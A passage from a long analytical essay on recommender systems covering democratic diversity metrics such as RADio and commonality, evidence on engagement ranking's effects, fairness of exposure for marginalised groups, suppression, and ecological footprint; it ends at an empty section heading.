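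Suppose a newspaper has a furious first-person article by a tenant who is about to be evicted. An editor with critical sympathies would put it at the top. A participatory editor might do the same if it would prompt readers to attend a council meeting. A deliberative editor would prefer an explainer that quotes both tenants and landlords, and a liberal editor would show the article to people who read about housing.

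The theories also differ on filter bubbles, in which people see mostly what they already agree with or care about. A deliberative theorist would consider these close to the worst thing a recommender can produce. Helberger points out that a liberal could welcome some of them as "expertise bubbles", where interested citizens learn more about a subject, and that a critical theorist could value them as places where marginalised people find the confidence to speak. Evidence that a feed is full of like-minded content is therefore not enough to show that it does harm.

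Vrijenhoek and colleagues consider none of the models inherently better and leave the choice to each media company. This is reasonable for a newspaper, whose readers can buy a different one. It is harder to justify for a platform that much of a country uses, where the objection that nobody elected the operator fully applies. Vrijenhoek's thesis covers only recommenders that news organisations build for themselves. Those organisations control the quality of what they publish and show readers a short list, whereas a social media platform does not write the posts and its feed is potentially endless.

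### Turning the theories into distances

The standard measure of diversity in recommender research is intra-list distance, the average dissimilarity between the items in a list. By this measure, a list containing a football report, a lasagne recipe and a horoscope is very diverse, but none of the four theorists would see it as evidence of a healthy public sphere.

Vrijenhoek and colleagues instead proposed five measures derived from the theories. A later version, called RADio, puts them on one scale from 0 to 1, and Vrijenhoek's thesis describes it in full. Each RADio measure is a distance between two distributions, which are sets of shares that add up to 100%, such as 60% politics and 40% sport. One distribution describes the recommended list and the other describes whatever the operator compares it with.

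| Measure | What it compares | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (topic) | Topics in the list and in the reader's history | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration (complexity) | Difficulty of the articles in the list and in the reader's history | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | News stories in two readers' lists | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | Strength of emotion in the list and in all available articles | – | Medium | Low | High |
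| Representation | Viewpoints in the list and in a target mix | – | Target: same as supply | Target: equal shares | Target: supply reversed |
| Alternative voices | Minority and majority people mentioned in the list and in all available articles | – | Medium | – | High |

The entries under each theory are the distances its supporters should want. For representation, the distance should always be low, but the target depends on the theory.

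To calculate the shares in a list, RADio gives each article a weight of 1 divided by its rank, then divides by the total of the weights. If P is the comparison distribution and Q the list's, the distance between them is

distance(P, Q) = √( H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q) )

Here M is the average of P and Q, and H is entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its shares. Entropy is the negative of the sum of each share multiplied by its base-2 logarithm. The expression under the root is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

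On a hypothetical news site, 70% of political mentions concern the government and 30% the opposition. A reader gets four articles, of which the top two mention only the government and the bottom two only the opposition. The weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so the articles count for 48%, 24%, 16% and 12% of the list. That gives the government 72% and the opposition 28%.

A deliberative editor wants equal shares, so P is 50% and 50%, and M is 61% and 39%. The entropies are 0.965 for M, 1 for P and 0.855 for Q. The sum under the root is 0.965 − 0.5 − 0.428 = 0.037, and its square root is 0.19. The other targets work in the same way:

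| Target | Government | Opposition | Distance from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as supply (participatory) | 70% | 30% | 0.02 |
| Equal (deliberative) | 50% | 50% | 0.19 |
| Supply reversed (critical) | 30% | 70% | 0.36 |

So the same four articles score as nearly perfect, mediocre or poor, depending on the theory. The scores also depend on rank. An editor who ignored rank would count two articles for each side and give the list a perfect score of 0 for equality.

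### What the scores miss

RADio's rank weights are doubtful. They make the first item in a list of ten count ten times as much as the last, but in the Reddit experiment by Chan and colleagues, people selected the top post only about one and a half times as often as the tenth. If readers of the news site behaved like that, the deliberative editor would have much less reason to complain.

A more serious problem is that a distance has no direction. Suppose people from minorities account for 20% of the people mentioned in the available articles. A list that omits them scores 0.33 on alternative voices, and so does a list in which they make up 57% of mentions. In the table, a high score is the goal for a critical editor, and both lists meet it equally well. Activation has the same defect. A tabloid whose recommendations are exactly as angry as its available articles scores 0, which is a success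 for calm deliberation according to the table. The 2020 versions of these two measures did have a direction, and it would help if operators reported the plain shares next to the RADio score.

Vrijenhoek tested RADio on four trained recommenders, a popularity ranking and a random selection, using a public dataset of readers' behaviour on Microsoft News in 2019. The random selection had the largest distance on every measure. On alternative voices it scored 0.07, while the trained recommenders scored about 0.04. Vrijenhoek rightly rejects the literal conclusion that a critical newsroom should choose its articles at random, because a selection can be further from the usual mix without being better.

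Each measure also relies on a rough substitute for what it is supposed to capture:

- **Calibration** compares the list with what the reader clicked before. Earlier recommendations influenced those clicks, so a good score may only mean that the recommender agrees with itself.
- **Fragmentation** depends on software that groups articles into stories. It compares topics only, so two readers can share every story and get opposite accounts of each.
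- **Activation** uses the strength of positive or negative language. A joyful report of a cup final counts as much as a call to protest, and Vrijenhoek and colleagues concede that anger makes some people act and others withdraw.
- **Representation** counts mentions of politicians and parties, because software cannot yet reliably extract opinions. It also treats all parties as equally different, so replacing one left-wing party with another costs as much as replacing it with the far right.
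- **Alternative voices** counted someone in the Microsoft test as a minority voice if the software could not match the name to a Wikipedia page. An unknown dentist from the majority qualifies, and a famous politician from a minority does not. A hostile mention counts as much as an interview.

All the measures that compare the list with the available articles also miss gaps in the articles themselves. If a newsroom never covers a party, a feed without that party matches the supply. Vrijenhoek suggests using an outside comparison, such as competitors' coverage or the distribution of parties in government.

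Such measures are easy to game. If a mention counts as a viewpoint, a writer can add one by naming the opposition in the last paragraph and changing nothing else. An operator can also change the score by choosing broader or finer categories. For the same recommendations on the Microsoft data, the average topic distance was about 0.6 with broad categories and about 0.8 with subcategories. Operators can also optimise a recommender directly for the scores. *D-RDW* (2025) describes an algorithm that achieves top results on almost all RADio measures. Its designers aimed for large distances because the articles in their dataset did not mention parties equally. This is a sensible choice, but a reader could not tell from the scores alone that they had made it.

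Vrijenhoek warns of "ethics-washing", in which an operator keeps a metric only as a formality, and of outsiders who learn to use the metrics to boost their own content. The most useful protection is to fix and publish the categories, the comparison and the target before anyone sees the results. Editors should also read some of the recommendation lists.

### Commonality and the public broadcasters

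RADio was designed for news, but people also learn about one another from films, songs and novels. *Commonality in Recommender Systems* (Ferraro, Ferreira et al., 2023) proposes a measure for these called commonality. It estimates how far a recommender makes a whole population familiar with categories of work that human editors have chosen, such as films by women or music from West Africa.

The calculation starts with one user. The share of the category's items that appear in the first k places says how much of the category someone would meet by reading down to place k. Since people stop at different places, the formula averages over the possible stopping points, which gives that user's familiarity F. Commonality then multiplies the familiarity of all users:

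commonality = F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₘ

Multiplying is important because it lowers commonality when familiarity is uneven. If two users each have a familiarity of 0.5, commonality is 0.25. If one has 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is still 0.5 but commonality falls to 0.09. If either user has a familiarity of 0, commonality is 0, however high the other user's familiarity is.

Ferraro and colleagues tested the commonality measure on public data about films, music and books. For films and books, commonality had little relation to recommendation accuracy. Mixing promoted items into personalised lists raised commonality while accuracy declined gradually. They did not test whether people become more tolerant or better informed, and they acknowledge that they have no outside quantity to validate the measure against.

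The name also overstates what the formula measures. Two users who are each shown half of the West African films count as equally familiar with the category, even if they have no film in common. The formula assumes that everyone starts with the same background and that users know something about a film once it has appeared in their list. An operator can improve its score by asking editors to choose a smaller category, because it is easier to show everyone ten films than a thousand.

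Commonality is based on the principles of public-service media, meaning broadcasters such as the BBC that are accountable to the public and often publicly funded. These principles include universality, diversity and citizenship. Universality means serving everyone and giving them some experiences in common. Ferraro and colleagues therefore multiply instead of averaging, because serving half the country twice as well does not make up for failing to serve the other half.

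These broadcasters have a stronger claim than commercial platforms to the right to steer the public, because they have a written mandate and are supposed to be independent of the government of the day, although Ferraro and colleagues admit that this independence can be fragile. Helberger thinks a deliberative recommender is viable for them but unlikely to appear on social media.

Even when a mandate settles who may choose the goal, somebody still has to turn that goal into a metric. Vrijenhoek quotes BBC staff who wrote that they needed to devise metrics for the values in their editorial guidelines. Staff at the German broadcaster ZDF similarly found public values harder to evaluate than ordinary machine-learning scores. Personalisation is also in tension with giving everyone a common experience. Helberger mentions a practical way round this tension, in which editors put the stories that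 everybody should see on a shared front page and the recommender suggests background and further reading. This approach limits the damage a poor metric can do, so a broadcaster that doubts its metrics should probably start with it.

### What engagement ranking does to a feed

Engagement ranking could harm public discourse by filling feeds with hostile posts, or by changing what people think and feel after reading them. There is much better evidence that it changes what appears in feeds than that it changes what people think and feel.

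Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

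The ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile towards the other political side, both by 0.24 standard deviations. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and one of 0.5 is medium. Among political tweets, the ranked ones expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. After reading the ranked tweets, participants felt somewhat worse about the other side (0.17) and slightly better about their own (0.08).

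Participants also said whether they wanted to see more tweets of each kind. Overall they liked the ranked tweets very slightly better than the newest ones (0.06), but they liked the ranked political tweets less (0.18). The political result is the most important in the study, because a feed that shows people political posts they say they don't want fails by the liberal standard, which is the one most sympathetic to personalisation. Anger and partisanship are less decisive measures, since a critical theorist may have no objection to anger and a liberal has none to partisan reading that people choose.

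Ranking a feed by what users say they want only partly reduces hostility. Milli and colleagues re-ranked about twenty tweets per person by stated preference, and anger and hostility fell. This was mostly because the new ranking removed tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When they broke ties in favour of tweets without such attacks, the attacks fell sharply and the feed did not become more one-sided. With only about twenty tweets to choose from, though, there may have been few civil ones from the other side.

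In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) used experiments on Americans in 2025 to test one possible reason why engagement ranking would favour extreme material when most people are not extreme. In the first experiment, 432 people saw ten articles about the same event in random order, clicked on one, and said whether they would like or share it. Nearly half of those with strong left-wing or right-wing views said they would, compared with 30–40% of the others. People also preferred articles from their own side and clicked somewhat more on articles near the top.

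In the second experiment, 1,534 people saw article rankings that earlier participants had shaped. One version counted only clicks and was the same for everyone. The other kept separate rankings for left, centre and right, and gave heavy weight to likes and shares. Under the second version, left-wing and right-wing participants clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side, and the extra clicks mostly replaced clicks on centrist articles. The most active users push their favourites up the list, and milder users then click on them.

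The design exaggerates the effect in some respects. An article gained 101 points if someone liked or shared it and 1 point if they only clicked on it, whereas Facebook gave a reshare at most 30 times the weight of a like. The groups also had no influence on one another's rankings. The experiment changed personalisation and the engagement reward together, so only the accompanying simulations can separate their effects. In the simulations, both effects grew steadily as the settings were raised from low values, and personalisation did more to drive the two sides apart.

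*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants spent a week with each type of Twitter timeline. The algorithmic timeline contained less news than the chronological one, but its news came from less extreme, less like-minded and slightly more reliable sources. This need not contradict Milli and colleagues, who rated every tweet, whereas this study classified news sources. A timeline can show less news from better sources and also show more angry tweets from strangers.

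### What it does to people

The largest studies of how ranking affects people's attitudes were run on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election, in collaboration with Meta, which owns both. D'Ignazi and colleagues report that ranking strongly affected what people saw and how they engaged with it, but had limited short-term effects on attitudes. One of these experiments, by Guess and colleagues (2023), tested for changes in affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings towards their own political side and towards the other. According to Milli and colleagues, it found no significant effect at any point between two weeks and three months after the start.

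Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* gives the number of participants as 4,965. People who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more and became more conservative on current issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, according to the study, as quoted in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They were also 5.5 points more likely to consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

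People who moved in the opposite direction showed no comparable change. Gauthier and colleagues offer a convincing explanation. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional media, and people who saw the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists. They kept following these activists after the algorithm was turned off, so their chronological feed still contained the activists' posts.

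This largely reconciles the findings on X with those on Facebook. The Meta experiments removed the algorithm for people who had used it for years, so they could not show whether it had already shaped those people's views. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect from switching the algorithm off. Such a null result is weak evidence that switching it on was harmless, because the effects of an algorithm may persist after it is removed.

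The studies also measured different things. Milli and colleagues asked how people felt immediately after each tweet, and those feelings may fade within hours. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in opinions about current issues but not in party allegiance. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that deeper identities may take much longer than a few weeks to shift. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) points out that neither switch on X affected affective polarisation. The Facebook result was the same, so experiments have not shown that engagement ranking makes Americans hate each other.

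Ranking can still affect such feelings. Replacing a whole algorithm changes many things at once, including the amount of news and the range of authors, and some of these changes may cancel out. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports that moving only hostile partisan posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users changed affective polarisation.

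The move towards conservative priorities is worrying because a single company's ranking caused it. People change their minds, and deliberative theorists hope that they will, so a move in either political direction is not in itself a sign of an unhealthy public sphere. Liberals fear this concentration of power over opinion. No measure in RADio would detect it, because RADio compares lists with other lists and does not measure what readers come to believe.

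Like A/B tests, all these field experiments miss any harm that also reaches the comparison group. If engagement ranking leads politicians and journalists to write angrier posts, people with a chronological feed will see those posts too. Milli and colleagues raise this possibility about both their own results and Meta's. An operator could look for this effect by tracking the tone of new posts after changing a ranking weight for everyone, but it would then have no unaffected group for comparison.

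## Marginalised communities: fair exposure, safety and suppression

Critical theorists want feeds to give prominence to marginalised people, meaning people with less power or security than others because of, for example, their ethnicity, disability, gender or sexuality. This assumes that attention helps them, which it often does. But a recommender can fail marginalised people in three ways, and more attention remedies only one of these failures.

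A recommender can serve marginalised users worse than others. To look for such differences, Kheya (2025) compared the films that several recommenders suggested to men and to women, counting the action and romance films in each top ten and the share of the ten that suited the user. Unequal recommendations matter more when they are for jobs. Krause, Göritz and Gratz (2025), in *The Effect of Gender De-biased Recommendations*, cite research in which women received recommendations for significantly lower-paid jobs than men did.

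A recommender can also reduce the audience for marginalised creators' work, and sometimes their income. It can also promote content that attacks them. Trans and non-binary TikTok users say they have little control over whether they see videos that malign them, according to *Characterizing Network Structure of Anti-Trans Actors on TikTok* (2025). Such videos can also harm people who have never used the app, if their neighbours watch the videos.

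Correcting the suppression of marginalised users can make them less safe. If TikTok shows a trans woman's videos to more people, some of the new viewers will be hostile. Transfeminine creators know that promotion brings both opportunity and attacks, and some have developed strategies to limit the attacks. For *Recommend Me?*, Smith, Satwani and colleagues (2024) held focus groups with 13 creators and dating-app users, who complained of too much exposure as well as too little. Most of the participants were white women, so the study probably misses much of what other groups experience. But earlier research that Smith and colleagues review found a similar problem among LGBTQ+ dating-app users, who could receive hateful messages when the app ignored their matching preferences.

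### Sharing exposure between groups

Fairness of exposure means dividing attention among the people or items in a ranking by a rule the operator can justify to them. In an example modelled on those in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018), six people apply for work as software engineers, and a recommender ranks them by relevance, defined here as the share of employers who would find each applicant suitable. Exposure decreases down the ranking according to the standard position discount.

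| Rank | Applicant | Relevance | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First man | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Second man | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Third man | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 4 | First woman | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Second woman | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Third woman | 0.77 | 0.36 |

The women's mean relevance is about 4% lower than the men's (0.78 versus 0.81), but the ranking gives them 45% less exposure on average (0.39 versus 0.71), and therefore much less opportunity.

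The size of the gap depends on how quickly attention falls down the list. If it fell as gently as in the Reddit experiment by Chan and colleagues, the women would get only about 11% less exposure than the men. Employers may well read a list of applicants differently from people browsing Reddit, so the gap on a job site could be larger.

**Equal exposure** gives both groups the same average exposure, 0.55 here. No single order of the six achieves this, so the recommender has to show different orders to different employers. It can alternate men and women, starting with a man for half the employers and a woman for the other half. By Singh and Joachims' measure, which adds up relevance multiplied by exposure, the lists become only 0.4% less useful.

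Their general method works with probabilities. Let uᵢ be the relevance of applicant i, vⱼ the exposure at rank j, and Pᵢⱼ the probability that applicant i appears at rank j. The computer chooses the probabilities that maximise

usefulness = Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ · Pᵢⱼ · vⱼ

while giving every applicant exactly one rank, every rank exactly one applicant, and both groups equal average exposure. All of these conditions are linear, so standard software can solve the problem efficiently. A second step breaks the probabilities down into a set of ordinary rankings, and the recommender draws one of them for each employer.

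Equal exposure is attractive because nobody has to trust the relevance scores, but this is also its weakness. If the three women had relevances of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the rule would produce the same lists as before, and every second applicant would be unsuitable.

**Exposure in proportion to merit** avoids this by making each group's exposure proportional to its mean relevance, so a small difference in relevance leads to only a small difference in exposure. The recommender can give the men an exposure of 0.56 and the women 0.54 by alternating as before and putting a man first for 57% of employers.

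But relevance is an estimate of what employers want, and Singh and Joachims admit in a footnote that the men's advantage might come from 3% of employers being prejudiced. The merit rule would then pass that prejudice on. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) explains that equal exposure corrects for disadvantages that distort the scores, whereas the merit rule corrects only for the steep fall in attention down the list.

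According to *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2024), the Dutch human rights institute held that users of a dating app may have ethnic preferences but that the app may not amplify them. The decision leaves open whether the app may reproduce those preferences without amplifying them. If it may, members of an unpopular minority have a weaker claim to exposure than members of a popular one, whereas everyone has the same claim if the app must ignore ethnic preferences.

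**Minimum shares** are the simplest rule, such as requiring at least one woman in the top three and two in the top five. Anyone can check compliance by counting, without making assumptions about attention. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) gives an example in which two groups contain equally many suitable candidates, but the model is less certain about one group. Rankings with minimum shares still selected far fewer suitable candidates from that group. A minimum can also act as a maximum if the operator stops looking once it has met the quota.

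None of these rules guarantees fairness to individuals. With equal exposure and alternating lists, the third man, whose relevance is 0.80, still gets less than half the exposure of the first, whose relevance is 0.82. Yan, Harvey and colleagues found in *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025) that engineers at large technology companies struggle even to define fairness for their recommenders. For jobs, a sensible compromise is to set a defensible minimum qualification and give groups equal exposure among the applicants who meet it. This prevents the absurd result with the unsuitable applicants and keeps who gets seen from depending on small, doubtful differences in score.

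### Ranking real job applicants

Amazon once built an experimental tool for ranking job applicants and scrapped it because it systematically scored women's CVs lower. In 2019 Geyik and colleagues published a method for rebalancing candidate lists by sensitive attributes and applied it to LinkedIn's candidate search. Both cases concern the people being ranked, but recruiters and employers also have views on what makes a list fair.

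Kaya and Bogers (2025), in *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, interviewed 40 people involved with Jobindex, which runs Denmark's largest job portal. They included recruiters, other staff, job seekers and company representatives. Jobindex's recommender compares the text of a job advert with more than 160,000 CVs and suggests candidates to a recruiter, who contacts the promising ones and encourages them to apply. People the recommender leaves out may never learn that the job existed.

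To find job seekers to interview, Kaya and Bogers surveyed members of the company's panel. Of the 246 who replied, 74 said they had experienced discrimination or unfair treatment while looking for work. Age was by far the most common suspected cause, followed by gender. These are suspicions, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. Still, an operator that based its idea of fairness on the worked example would balance men and women but might overlook people over 50.

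Candidates can also get fair exposure without getting a fair chance at a job, because a recruiter who sees a gender-balanced list can still call only the men. *Fair ranking* (Patro, Porcaro and colleagues, 2022) calls for research to focus more on impact. In a hiring system, this would mean checking who gets contacted and hired.

### When exposure does harm

All the rules so far treat exposure as a benefit. Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Exposure*, show what happens when it can also be a burden. They consider software agents that contact people on a dating platform on behalf of other users. Some people welcome such contact and others do not. A group's burden is

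burden = share of the group contacted × share of those contacts that are unwelcome

In a survey of 2,499 users of a dating platform, women were less willing than men to engage with such agents, by 0.30 standard deviations. An operator that contacts the most willing people first will therefore contact fewer women. To contact men and women at equal rates, it has to include women who are less keen, so more of the contacts with women are unwelcome. Leshchikova and colleagues prove that equal contact and equal burden are generally incompatible, and they use the survey to calculate the size of the conflict:

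| Share of all users contacted | Women's burden, if contact is equal (men = 1) | Women's contact rate, if burden is equal (men = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.69 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 1.29 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 1.13 | 0.91 |

Equal contact reduces the proportion of welcome contacts by only 0.2–2.3%. The operator therefore can't reject fairness on the grounds that it would lose too many welcome contacts, and has to decide which kind of fairness it wants.

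If poor data makes the model's estimates of willingness less accurate for one group, and the operator contacts only a small share of users, that group tends to get more contacts, but they go to the wrong members. An operator that tracked only contact rates would mistake this for progress.

These figures come from survey answers about one kind of contact and shouldn't be applied to videos, but the same reasoning applies to creators. If one in 1,000 viewers sent abuse to a trans creator and one in 10,000 sent abuse to other creators, the trans creator would get ten times as much abuse for the same number of views. The conflict remains even when two groups receive equal amounts of abuse, if it hurts one of them more.

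Who sees a creator matters, as well as how many people do. Bartley and Lerman (2024) argue that fairness of exposure on social media should take account of each user's social surroundings. An operator could show a trans creator's videos to more people who are likely to enjoy them, while avoiding viewers who have attacked similar ones. This would lose some chances to change minds, but it is hardly fair to expect creators to risk their safety for those chances.

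Measuring only total exposure can miss unfairness to users as well. A job site could show engineering vacancies only to men and nursing vacancies only to women, yet give both kinds the same number of views. The possible harms include lost economic opportunities and stronger stereotypes. *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* proposes measures that would detect this split by comparing how much exposure each group of items gets among each group of users.

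### Suppression, deliberate and learned

In December 2019 German journalists reported that TikTok had told its moderators to limit the reach of videos by disabled people and others it considered likely targets of bullying. The company said it had meant to protect them. If so, it tried to limit abuse by shrinking these creators' audiences without asking them. The following year, according to *Recommender Systems and Algorithmic Hate* (2022), TikTok apologised for shadow-banning some LGBTQIA+ content and hashtags, that is, making them harder to find without telling the creators.

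A recommender can produce the same result without any such instruction. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) describes how a recommender might learn to stop serving videos by LGBTQ+ creators because similar videos drew a lot of negative reactions. Some people try to cause this. Anti-trans users have a motive to falsely report queer videos, because the reports help train the recommender.

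X weights reports so heavily that a campaign of false ones could matter a great deal. If the campaign raised the predicted chance of a report from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5,000, the penalty would grow from about 0.002 to about 0.047, while a 1 in 50 chance of a like adds only 0.01. A good model would learn which viewers make the reports and rank the post lower mainly for them, which would even protect the creator, but a poor model would rank it lower for everyone.

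It is hard to tell how often suppression happens. Williams, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten Black women and non-binary creators about moderation on TikTok, and Smith and colleagues cite research in which transgender people, Black people and political conservatives had content and accounts removed most often. Interviews are good evidence of what creators experience but weak evidence of its cause, because a creator whose views drop sharply cannot see how the same video would have done if someone else had posted it. Most of Smith's participants were unsure how the recommender worked, and TikTok users often use "the algorithm" to mean both the recommender and the moderation system.

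The operator could settle many of these disputes by comparing the reach of similar posts by different groups, or by checking whether posts lose rank after a burst of false reports. In the EU, Article 17 of the DSA requires platforms to give creators reasons when they demote a post for being illegal or breaking the platform's terms. This covers what TikTok's moderators did, but it probably does not cover a low score that the recommender has learned to give, because nobody has decided that the post broke a rule.

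In Myanmar, the danger to the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, came from hateful content that was too prominent. In 2017 the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya out of the country. United Nations investigators concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hatred, and Facebook accepted that year that it had done too little to prevent this. Amnesty International argued in 2022 that Facebook's ranking had actively amplified the hatred, though it is difficult to separate the ranking's share of the blame from the shares of weak moderation and the army's own propaganda. Equal exposure for Rohingya creators would have done little to remedy this, so an operator also has to measure how often its recommender promotes attacks on a group, including attacks on members who do not use the service.

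### Pinterest's diversification by skin tone

The best-documented attempt to serve marginalised users better comes from Pinterest, where people search for pictures of things such as clothes, make-up and hairstyles. Some users were adding words for skin tones to their searches, which suggested that the ordinary results did not suit them. *Representation Online Matters* (Silva, Juneja et al., 2023) describes how the company responded.

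Pinterest uses a computer-vision model to sort pictures into several ranges of skin tone. When a user searches for fashion or beauty, Pinterest ensures that the candidates include pictures from every range. In the earliest version, the ranking step then took the best picture from each range in turn. A later version balances variety against predicted usefulness. Pinterest measures success by the share of searches in which every range appears in the top results.

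The company ran A/B tests for at least three weeks each, with a few million users per group for search and for related products:

| Test | Change in diversity measure | Effect on engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Search, October 2020 | +250% | Positive |
| Related products, September–November 2020 | +270% | Neutral |
| First feed for new users, September 2021 | +650% | Neutral |

When Pinterest introduced the later version for related products in 2022, diversity fell slightly, but the share of users who bought something rose by 1.3%, and clicks and saves rose by more than 5%.

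This is strong evidence that an operator can diversify results without losing engagement. The diversity percentages may be less impressive than they sound, because Silva and colleagues, who worked at Pinterest, do not give the starting levels. An increase of 650% could mean a rise from 2% of feeds to 15%. The measure also counts a range as present if it appears once in the top results, even in last place. It covers only pictures, so it does not show whether dark-skinned users found what they wanted or dark-skinned creators gained an audience.

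The last point matters because, as *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) explains, diversity and fairness to creators address different concerns. For example, Pinterest could fill its results with pictures of dark-skinned models and still take them all from the same three large brands.

### Knowing who belongs to a group

An operator can't compare how it treats disabled and non-disabled creators unless it knows which creators are disabled. But a record of who is disabled, gay or Rohingya can endanger the people in it. It may leak, an employee may misuse it, or a government may demand it. Stray and colleagues describe a related tension, in which a platform that infers someone has a disease might help them but would violate their privacy.

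Refusing to collect data such as gender does not make a recommender neutral. Krause and colleagues report that deleting gender from the data is widely considered ineffective, because it can be inferred from other information. In one study, a model could predict gender precisely even from anonymised CVs. An operator could likewise infer gender for a fairness check, but this would create the record that people may have wanted to avoid, and some of the inferences would be wrong. Inference works worst for people who do not fit the model's categories, such as non-binary people.

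EU data protection law generally forbids processing data about ethnic origin, health or sexual orientation, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Age and gender do not have this special protection. This makes it easier for a job portal to check for age and gender discrimination, the two problems Jobindex's job seekers suspected most often, than for racial discrimination.

There are several ways to reduce the danger:

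- **Label the items instead of the people.** Pinterest records the skin tone in a picture and does not try to predict a user's ethnicity. It also keeps the labels out of the data that train its ranking models. This works for fashion pictures, but a CV describes a person, so labelling the CV labels the applicant.
- **Ask a sample.** Kaya and Bogers learned that age was a common concern from 246 volunteers, without labelling 160,000 CVs. An operator can check its rankings on a similar sample and keep the answers away from the recommender. The people most at risk may be the least willing to take part, however.
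- **Reduce inequality among everyone.** The operator can limit how far attention concentrates on a few accounts, which requires no group data. *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (2024) makes the case for this with a study of Twitter. It cannot guarantee anything to a particular group, since the extra attention might go to people who already had plenty.

Starting with a sample is usually best, because it can show whether there is a problem before the operator collects more data. Permanent labels are justified only if the remedy needs them and the people concerned agree. For a group that faces persecution, the operator may have to accept never knowing exactly how fair the ranking is.

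### When users prefer the biased list

Even if an operator has the data and corrects the ranking, users may not like the result. In *User Acceptance of Gender Stereotypes in Automated Career Recommendations*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) had 202 students at an American university try a system that recommended subjects to study. One version learned from the choices of people of the student's own gender and recommended computer science only to men. The other removed gender from its profile of each student's interests and recommended computer science to men and women about equally.

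Students said whether they would consider each subject, with 1 point for yes, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for no. The biased version scored 0.372 and the debiased one 0.279. Students were least willing to consider subjects they thought the other gender dominated.

Krause and colleagues found serious flaws in this experiment. For example, the debiased version also corrected for the popularity of subjects, so students might have disliked its suggestions because they were obscure. The researchers ran a better-matched test with 762 German-speaking adults, who rated recommended courses. Women preferred the biased recommendations, while men showed no significant preference. Half of the participants read a short explanation of gender bias first, but it had no significant effect on their ratings.

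One possible reason for the difference is that women made up 74% of the people in the training data, so the biased model may have predicted women's preferences better. Both studies also measured what people said about hypothetical choices. In the American study, only 18% of the students were still open to suggestions about their subject.

This doesn't mean operators should keep the bias. People's preferences depend partly on what they expect to happen to them. Wang and colleagues point out that an unprejudiced woman may avoid a male-dominated career because she expects discrimination there. Lists also influence expectations. Krause and colleagues cite an image search study in which people rated stereotypical results more highly and the results changed their beliefs about how many women work in an occupation.

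*It's Not You, It's Me* simulated a music recommender that repeatedly retrains on its users' choices, and found that the re-ranking strategy affected fairness between male and female artists more than the users' behaviour did. Although this was a simulation, it is a reason to doubt that a biased list only reflects what people want, or that an operator can simply blame its users for one.

A recommender wrongs a woman if it hides engineering from her because of her gender, but not if it puts nursing at the top of her list when she wants to study nursing. An operator can therefore follow the interests she has shown while making sure that her gender does not remove options from the list. Similarly, Pinterest let users' taste in clothes shape the results and varied only the skin tone of the models, which may help explain why its users did not object.

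Because some users prefer biased lists, operators who test a correction and launch only the version that users rate higher may keep the bias every time. They should decide before the test how much user satisfaction they are willing to give up, and should report the results for each group separately. In the German experiment, only the women preferred the biased list, which an overall average would have hidden.

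## Ecological footprint: computing energy and the consumption a recommender promotes

Some users prefer gender-biased recommendations, but few seem to care about how recommendations affect the climate. *Towards Carbon Footprint-Aware Recommender Systems for Greener Item Recommendation* (Kalisvaart, Mansoury and colleagues, 2025) estimated the emissions of 5,605 Food.com recipes by adding up those of their ingredients. People rated high-emission and low-emission recipes similarly, and recommenders trained on those ratings produced lists that were hardly greener than a random selection.

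An operator that cares about its ecological footprint therefore has to measure it separately. The footprint has three parts:

| Part | What causes it | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Training the model and producing recommendations | Electricity used × emissions per unit of electricity |
| Extra use | Autoplay, longer sessions, repeat visits | Extra hours of use × emissions per hour |
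| Consumption | Purchases, meals and journeys that people choose because of a recommendation | Number of changed choices × difference in emissions between the old choice and the new one |

The usual unit is CO₂ equivalent (CO₂e), the amount of carbon dioxide that would warm the climate as much as the gases emitted. It leaves out water use, electronic waste and damage to places. For example, a recommender could have very low CO₂e emissions even if it sends too many walkers through a wildlife reserve.

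### Training and serving the model

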